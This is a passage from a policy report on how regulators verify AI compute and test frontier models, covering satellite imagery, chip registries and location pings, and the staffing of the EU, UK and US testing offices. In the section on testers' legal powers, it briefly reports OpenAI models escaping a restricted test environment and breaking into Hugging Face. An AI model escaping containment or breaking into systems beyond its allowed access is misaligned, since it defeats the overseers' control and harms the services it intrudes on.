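In March 2025, Ukraine lost access to a portal through which the US government shares commercial satellite imagery it has bought. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended access when President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Maxar, which runs the portal, confirmed that Washington had decided to suspend the Ukrainian accounts, Arab News reported. Users had access again by 12 March,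 the day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

The satellites kept working throughout, and several industry sources told Breaking Defense that the US government hadn't stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. Maxar said it had contracts with dozens of allied and partner governments, and that each customer decided how to share its data. A government with its own contract was therefore safer than one that relied on Washington's. A second supplier in another country would make it safer still, since a company's home government can restrict what the company sells.

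A gap of a few days in satellite images would hardly matter to a compute regulator, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. If the gap lasted a year, the regulator could miss the construction of a whole building, although it could still see the finished one. The bigger danger is that a supplier's government cuts off access during a dispute over its own companies' compliance, when the regulator most needs the images. If budget cuts led Washington to buy fewer images, the partners who use its portal would also have fewer.

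### How fast a chip registry goes out of date

Because small sites are hard to see, a regulator may do better to track the chips. A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. In the earlier example, it would show that a reseller had bought 12,000 H100s, and an official could ask the reseller where the chips went. This works only if owners have to report each resale and move, and if someone checks the reports.

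A registry is also only useful while officials keep adding to it. Suppose it is complete when recording stops, and the world's stock of chips then grows by a factor G each year. After T years, the stock is Gᵀ times as large as the recorded part. If no chips retire, then

unrecorded share = 1 − G^(−T)

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, puts growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. This figure measures growth in sales, not in the total stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock ends up growing at nearly the same rate because recent sales make up most of it. So 2.5 is a reasonable current value for G.

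| Time without recording | Unrecorded share if G = 2.5 | Unrecorded share if G = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 26% |
| 6 months | 37% | 45% |
| 1 year | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 84% | 91% |

Even with the slower growth, a registry that starts out complete will miss more than half of the world's AI computing power after a year without updates. Most government records go out of date far more slowly. A land registry that went a year without updates would still be right about most properties.

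These shares measure computing power. The share of individual chips missing would be smaller, because new chips are more powerful than old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled. But the formula assumes that existing registry entries stay correct, and some would become wrong as owners sell, move and throw away chips.

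Officials can fill part of the gap afterwards. Manufacturers should still have records of what they made and who first bought it, and customs records show some movements between countries. Neither will show where a chip went after a private resale, so officials would have to visit or take the owner's word for it. The IAEA has had similar trouble in Iran since it lost continuity of knowledge there.

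### Asking a chip where it is

A location check could keep a registry up to date without a visit. In most proposals, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal (a "ping") to the chip and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS isn't suitable because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

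No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server five milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip about 2,500 kilometres away in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer, and a smuggler could only lengthen that delay.

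A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since a busy network can delay a signal even from the building next door. Officials would have to treat it as a reason to look further. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method can show that a chip is no further away than its intended buyer, but it doesn't give an exact position.

Researchers disagree about the cost. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that pings would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings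 have had too little attention. Inspectors would still have to follow up the leads in person.

One of these shortcomings is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so it wouldn't help much with the undeclared building if this was across town from the declared one.

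Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster for an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right about context, and CSET also accepts that pings can't show who is using a chip. The claim about feasibility looks weaker now that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has begun using its own location software.

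### What Nvidia's software can show

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It sends data from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). In early November 2026, most customers could still choose whether to use it, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from all of those who did, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported. On 30 November, the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It didn't give a start date or say which chips the requirement covers.

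More than 100,000 chips already use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, according to the company's own count in Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is a small share of the world's AI chips, which in January 2026 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even if each chip that uses the tool were worth three H100s, they would make up only about 2% of that computing power.

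The evidence is also stronger for newer chips. The tool works with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but only the two later generations can provide cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and unaltered, so the H100s in the earlier example would lack it. Voltgrid News, citing another outlet, reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

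A regulator should also be careful about who runs the checks. Nvidia earns money from sales that the checks might stop, and the operator controls the servers that run the program. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Outside auditors could help with visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that BIS has no system for accrediting them.

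### The American location bill

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

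The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But the company's announcement a few weeks later is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.

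The act may not lead to pings. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and pings as acceptable methods, and allows for others. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), again includes periodic audits and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a company could move its chips before the auditors arrive. The criticism is fair, but the department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

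If the final act keeps the one-year limit, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. It would cover chips exported from the United States. A regulator that wanted to limit training by American companies at home would need a separate law, and neither law would cover chips that China makes for itself.

### Devices that check what chips did

Location says nothing about use, so some researchers want to attach monitoring devices to the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six "layers" of verification for rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months:

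- Security features inside the chips would log traces of what the chips had run.
- Network taps would copy the data that pass between chips, to compare with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Officials would interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies would collect their own evidence.

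Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures only as a supplement to these layers. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and it hadn't gone through peer review.

Nobody could rely on the three hardware layers in 2026. Some of the security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until research and manufacturing progress substantially. States could add some versions of the taps and sensors to chips already in use, but engineers still need to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, develop enclosures that prevent tampering with the servers, and find ways to detect fake data. Each side would also have to be sure that the other's devices weren't stealing its models.

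The three layers that depend on people (the whistleblower programme, interviews and spies) are closer to ready. If each had an even chance of missing a violation, and the chances were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. In practice they are likely to fail together, because a company that shares its secret with only a few loyal employees hinders all three.

### What informants supply and what they need

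An employee can report things that no satellite or registry would show, such as that a second building exists, that someone edited the logs before a visit, or that a cluster the company said was serving customers spent a month training a model. An informant may also know whether a violation was deliberate, which affects the penalty. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

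The chance that someone reports the second building depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. In a simple model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only ten know, it is about 18%. The real chances are probably lower, because a company will pick people it trusts for such work. But it is difficult to install 12,000 chips, connect the power and maintain the cooling with only ten people.

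Informants need a confidential way to report, protection from dismissal and, in many cases, money, since they may give up a well-paid career. The EU's AI Office already has a reporting tool. In the United States, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, but it then stalled, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. If the House doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

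A law like this would do little for an employee in a country whose government is breaking an agreement. That person risks prison or worse, and may need a contact abroad and help leaving the country. Baker and colleagues discuss protection from state suppression as a problem any international programme would have to solve.

The regulator also needs staff who can tell a serious tip from one made out of spite. For the second building, an analyst would look at old satellite pictures, ask the utility for its meter readings and trace the chips through the reseller. An inspector would then have to go in. If nobody has time to do this, employees will eventually hear that reporting is pointless. In the invented example, cutting each employee's chance of reporting from 2% to 1% would lower the chance that the regulator hears about the building from 64% to 39%.

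## Offices that test frontier models: staff, money and access

Suppose a tip leads inspectors to the undeclared building, and the chip count shows that the company trained a model above the legal limit. The regulator still needs someone to test the model, preferably before release, to learn whether it is dangerous.

The EU, Britain and the United States each have a government office that tests frontier models. The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but a small testing unit. Britain's AI Security Institute has more staff and money but no power over companies. The American office also has no power over companies, has little money, and lost much of its independence in 2026. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until that autumn, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

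### What testers need

Testers try to get a model to do harmful things, such as break into a computer network, and check whether its safeguards stop it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks without waiting for instructions, take more work to test, and testers need their logs as well as the model. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, explains in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that when an agent books a flight, it may make a huge mistake along the way that a tester would miss by checking only the booking and not every step.

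Testing offices also need the developer's own records. Developers make many judgements that affect how safe a model appears, such as which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but a regulator would still need people with enough experience to know when a company had stopped testing too early.

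A regulator can test a model on the developer's servers or run a copy on its own machines. On the developer's servers, the developer may be able to watch what the testers try. To run its own copy, the regulator needs enough chips and very good security, because a thief could steal the model by copying its files. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some American lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

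Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but they give access voluntarily, and the Associated Press notes that they can limit it or stop using the evaluators. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, Martino Lena reports.

Finally, testers need a legal way to turn findings into orders. The AI Act gives the AI Office one, but the Office's powers are less clear before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Office could act, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This gap is serious because a developer could use a dangerous model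 internally for months before releasing it.

The sizing formula for inspectors also works for testers. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies submit 20 models a year and six people spend 30 working days testing each one. That is 3,600 person-days, so if each tester can spend 150 days a year on tests, the office needs 24 testers. If each model takes twice as long to test, as agents might, it needs 48.

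### How many people the AI Office has

Press reports put the AI Office's safety unit at 36 to 38 people when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. Politico counted 37, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A Commission official gave 38 to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A few arrivals and departures, or whether the count included the head of the unit, could explain these differences. In a parliamentary reply, Virkkunen gave a figure of "over 40", most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

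The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes a new team of 38, and seems to have mistaken the proposed posts for people about to start work.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is close to the size of the safety unit alone, but the regulation and compliance unit has another 34 people. Together the two units have about 72 of the Office's roughly 145 staff, or 71 according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest work in four units that deal with subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and health.

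In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts called on the Commission to go from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). This short Czech report doesn't name the signatories or explain how they arrived at 160, so the target is hard to assess. SaferAI was also behind an open letter in July, which urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". It may be a different letter, and Soares doesn't mention a staffing target in it.

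The safety unit would have to grow by about 30 people a year to reach 160 by 2030. If it received all 38 of the proposed posts, it would have about 76 people, just under half the target, but it will have to share those posts with the compliance unit.

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units need at least 200 people in total, nearly three times their current staff. In the invented example above, 24 testers would take up almost two-thirds of the safety unit, which also has to question companies and study their answers. The unit is probably large enough to examine a few models closely, but not to check every developer routinely.

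The Office therefore has to choose what to look at. Touzet would concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control because those make headlines. Touzet's approach makes more sense for a regulator that limits frontier training, since only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs.

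The Office isn't independent of politics either. It belongs to the Commission, whose leaders also have to consider Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington. In July, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". It isn't known whether such threats have affected any decision about AI.

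### Britain's institute has money but no powers

The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million.

Two comparisons with the American centre imply that the British institute has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's funding, but it counts about $15 million for the centre by including half of a two-year loan. Transformer also gives the institute more than three times the centre's staff. If the institute still had about 250 people, the centre had at most about 80.

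| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145, of whom 38 are in the safety unit | About 250, of whom 90 are technical (2025) | Perhaps 80 at most |
| Money | €46.5 million (2025 figure, period unclear) | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years |
| Can compel access to a model | Yes | No | No |
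| Can order a company to change or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Answers to | European Commission | British government | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |

The British institute can't order a company to do anything, but companies seem to find its work useful. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Transformer reports that neither company's documentation lists any from CAISI. This suggests that the better-funded British institute found more, although companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported findings that they left out.

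The institute also has influence inside government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But if a company refused to let it test a model, or ignored its findings, the institute would have to persuade ministers or Parliament to act.

### The American centre in 2026

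The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. An executive order asks companies to submit new models for review but doesn't require it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

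In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Fall resigned in July after about three months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre had its new name, CAISSI, by 12 October. That day, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's summary. In early November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director,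 and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in.

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. This is plausible, since the White House makes the important decisions about AI and needs technical advice quickly. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

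Supporters of the change think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the AI industry. Outsiders have been less able to check for this since the centre stopped publishing.

### Money, authority and independence

The centre lost two directors and stopped publishing in a year when it had more to spend than before, so lack of money wasn't the cause. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The loan, from a federal fund for modernising technology, added about $5 million.

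The low budget limits how many models the centre can test and how thoroughly, but its staff are capable. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

The centre's lack of authority became clear when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The American government can block a frontier model, but no law requires it to consult the centre or requires companies to act on the centre's findings.

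The centre could produce better reports with ten times the budget, but officials would still be free to ignore them. A law requiring officials to act on its findings would help, but only if political appointees couldn't change the findings first. The centre would also need some protection for its director and its right to publish.

Moving closer to the White House could give the centre more influence but less independence. The two don't always conflict, since Leung advises the British prime minister and the institute's findings still appear in companies' published documents. It matters more whether an office can release an unwelcome result, which CAISSI apparently can't.

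Even voluntary promises are hard to monitor. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them. CAISSI would be an obvious choice for the job, but it has no power to demand records and no longer publishes its results.

### The bill to put the centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for an administration to close it or change its job. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

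Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks this is far too little. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre needed. Transformer reports that House rules also barred the bill from authorising more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

The disagreement is mainly about the amount. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Kratsios told the committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A budget of $100 million would be slightly more than the British institute's estimated budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million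 the centre could do what it does now, only a little better.

Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised funds each year. The bill wouldn't give the centre power over companies, but it would order a study of whether the centre should have more authority and leave NIST. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would have the centre license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would need an auditor, but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

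H.R. 9363 has made no clear progress since the committee vote. Like the bill to reward whistleblowers, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help, since Lofgren and other Democrats want a larger centre. But the committee vote was unanimous, which shows that party opposition didn't hold the bill back.

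The centre's funding for 2027 is also unsettled. Congress has until 11 December to agree on spending, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) describes the negotiations as deadlocked. Some Democrats want a stopgap law that would last into early 2027. Such laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so the centre would probably stay at about $10 million a year for longer.

### Why all three struggle to hire

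AI companies want to hire most of the people who can test a frontier model. The AI Office recently advertised jobs at about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The American centre's entire $10 million would pay for between three and 20 senior engineers at the industry salaries given earlier.

European pay scales leave little room to negotiate, and hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

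In autumn 2025 the Office had just over 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had 145. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole Office, filled in. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

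Britain's institute has grown faster than the AI Office, reaching 250 people in about two years while the AI Office reached 145 in about the same time. The institute pays more than usual civil-service salaries, accepts almost any nationality for many technical jobs and avoids much of the normal bureaucracy. Still, only a little over a third of its staff were technical, and it can't match industry pay either. One of the AI Office's early hires came from the institute, and at least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025.

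Former employees of AI companies are an obvious source of testers because they know how developers build and check models. Some may still feel loyal to their old employer or own shares in it, so a regulator needs rules on conflicts of interest. The removal of Burns may also discourage former employees from applying if they think a previous job at Anthropic could end their government career within days.

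Kratsios wants the American centre to offer "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government for a limited time. This would suit people who don't want to give up an industry salary for good, though the centre would have to keep finding replacements. The pending bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" that the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too, so the centre could eventually have money for more testers than it can legally hire.

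## How capacity decays and how long rebuilding takes

A regulator that hires slowly can still keep its size if few people leave. If many leave, it shrinks even on an unchanged budget. A simple formula treats capacity as a stock, like the water in a leaking tank:

next year's capacity = (1 − decay rate) × this year's capacity + newly trained capacity

The decay rate is the share of capacity a regulator would lose in a year if it replaced nothing. If 10% of its 300 inspectors leave each year, the regulator has to train 30 people a year to stay at 300. If it trains nobody, it loses half its inspectors in six to seven years. At 20%, it has to train 60 people a year, and if it trains nobody, it loses half its inspectors in just over three years.

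The formula also works for records. In a chip registry, new capacity is the entries officials add, and the decay rate is about 60% a year at recent rates of chip growth. Legal powers and access fit the formula less well, because a regulator can lose them in a day.

### How a regulator loses capacity

When a government cuts a regulator's budget, managers will probably look first for savings that don't require dismissing anyone, such as travel, satellite pictures and outside contracts. The inspectors keep their jobs but make fewer visits. Once funding returns, the regulator can restore most of this within weeks, because it can buy flights and pictures again. But it can't recover records that were never made, such as footage of a data hall from the three months when its camera was unplugged.

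A hiring freeze reduces capacity more slowly and is harder to reverse. The inspectorate keeps everyone who wants to stay, but it can't choose who leaves, and people with the best offers elsewhere are likely to go first. In a compute inspectorate, those are the machine-learning engineers who check workloads. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 300 inspectors do this work and 40% of them leave each year, compared with about 18% of the other 270. After two years, total headcount has fallen by a little over a third, which badly understates the loss of capacity to check workloads, because only 11 of the 30 engineers are left.

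Diversion is harder to see from outside, because the inspectors stay on the payroll but do other work, such as processing export licences. The skills lost this way may also be the easiest to recover. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* followed doctors in the US military, which assigns them to combat deployments almost at random, so researchers can isolate the effect of time away from normal practice. In the first two months after surgeons returned, their patients' readmission rates were 48% higher, but the surgeons were back to normal within six months. Obstetricians performed caesarean sections at a higher rate for up to nine months, which suggests that their clinical judgement had changed too. If inspectors are similar, a regulator that recalls them will need months to restore their skills, and it shouldn't send them alone to a contested site in the first few weeks.

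Legal authority can disappear overnight when a law expires, a court strikes down a rule or a new president revokes an order, as Trump did with the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator still has its staff and equipment but can't use them. A legislature can restore the power with one vote, but finding out what companies did in the meantime is much harder, since they may have had no duty to keep records. If the lapse lasts long enough, the staff will also look for other jobs.

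Inspectors who have been denied access can return as soon as the host allows it, but they have lost continuity of knowledge and have to count everything again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recount takes three times as long as a normal visit of 15 inspector-days. In a country with 50 sites, that is 2,250 inspector-days, or a year's field time for about 22 inspectors. The recount can establish which chips are there now, but not how they were used while the inspectors were away.

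New hardware makes inspectors' skills outdated even if nobody leaves and the budget stays the same. An inspector who learned to check H100s may not recognise signs of tampering on a newer chip, or know how many operations it can perform. A short course and some new chips to practise on could fix this fairly quickly if the manufacturer helps. The old skills keep some value while data centres still run old chips.

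*Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) adds lost records and decaying social networks to the ways organisations forget. A compute regulator's network might include an engineer at the electricity company who explains odd meter readings, or a reseller who mentions an unusual order. When the official who knows these people leaves, the successor may inherit their phone numbers, but not the relationships.

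### Two years of frozen hiring in the invented inspectorate

The hypothetical inspectorate begins with 300 trained inspectors for 500 data centres. The government freezes hiring for two years, and 20% of the inspectors leave each year. This leaves 240 after one year and 192 after two.

When funding returns, the inspectorate hires 60 recruits a year, and the share of trained inspectors who leave falls to 10% a year. Each recruit takes two years to train, so the first 60, hired over the first year, finish during the third. Until then, nobody replaces the trained inspectors who leave.

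The table gives the number of trained inspectors at the end of each year. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption. All the figures are invented.

| Years since funding returned | Main example | 20% keep leaving each year | Training takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| 1 | 173 | 154 | 173 |
| 2 | 156 | 123 | 216 |
| 3 | 200 | 158 | 254 |
| 4 | 240 | 187 | 289 |
| 5 | 276 | 209 | 320 |
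| 6 | 308 | 227 | 348 |

In the main example, the number of trained inspectors keeps falling for two years after funding returns, to about 156, and passes 300 only in the sixth year. At the low point, the inspectorate can make about 1,040 visits a year, or roughly two per site, instead of 2,000. If visits are made on random dates, the chance that at least one happens during a 29-day training run at a given site drops from 28% to 16%.

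The inspectorate's year-end shortfalls below 300 inspectors add up to about 620 inspector-years. Almost three-quarters of that total comes after the government has restored funding.

The leaving rate matters more than the length of training. If 20% of inspectors keep leaving each year, the inspectorate never gets back to 300, because at that size it would lose 60 people a year, as many as it trains. Cutting training to one year raises the lowest number of inspectors to 173 and brings recovery forward by a year.

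Going back to normal recruitment isn't enough either. If 10% of inspectors leave each year, hiring 30 a year keeps an inspectorate at 300. But if the shrunken inspectorate hired only 30 a year, it would have about 205 inspectors six years after funding was restored.

Most of the example's simplifications make the recovery look too easy. It treats a new graduate as equal to a veteran, and it assumes that no trainee drops out and that the inspectorate finds 60 good candidates every year, when the IAEA's recent classes had 11 people. It also assumes that no inspectors leave the field to teach. If each full-time teacher can handle six trainees, the 120 trainees at the low point need 20 teachers, which leaves only 136 inspectors for visits.

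In one respect the example overstates the loss, because it leaves out anyone who was already in training when the freeze began. If two classes of 30 had been in training, the inspectorate would still have 246 inspectors when hiring resumed, and would reach its low point of 199 two years later. A government that saw the figure of 246 might well conclude that the freeze had done little harm.

The estimate also assumes that the number of data centres stays at 500 for eight years, which is hard to believe. If that number grew by 10% a year, the inspectorate would need about 640 inspectors by the time it had just over 300. It could never reach 640, because with 60 recruits a year and 10% of inspectors leaving annually, its size levels off at 600.

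### When losses multiply

Suppose a penalty needs a correct registry entry, an inspector who gets in and a lawyer who proves the case, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. The success rates multiply, as they did for the undeclared second building, so the regulator succeeds in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases. Losing a fifth of the capacity in each department therefore removes almost half of the regulator's ability to punish breaches.

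If each part loses another 20% in the following year, the regulator can punish only 26% of breaches. Repairing one part doesn't help much. With a perfect registry and the other two parts still at 80%, the share of breaches it can punish rises from 51% to 64%. To punish 80% of breaches, the regulator would have to bring every part up to about 93%.

Losses multiply like this only when each stage fails in a share of the cases that reach it, for example because the registry is wrong about one building in five. Staff losses may not multiply. If the regulator loses a fifth of its inspectors and a fifth of its lawyers, the inspectors bring back a fifth fewer cases, and the remaining lawyers may be able to handle all of them. If they can, the regulator completes 80% of its old caseload. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the buildings missing from the registry are also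 the ones that inspectors can't enter, the regulator loses fewer cases than calculated.

A regulator is more robust when it has several ways to do the same job. If it loses access to satellite images, for example, it can still use electricity data or informants to find a building. But it may have only one legal route to a penalty.

### How fast organisations forget

People who leave take their experience with them, and those who stay can get out of practice. Economists call the combined loss organisational forgetting. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple looked for it in American shipyards of the Second World War. An ordinary learning curve measures a shipyard's experience by the number of ships it has ever built. They instead let experience shrink by a fixed proportion every month:

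this month's experience = share retained × last month's experience + last month's output

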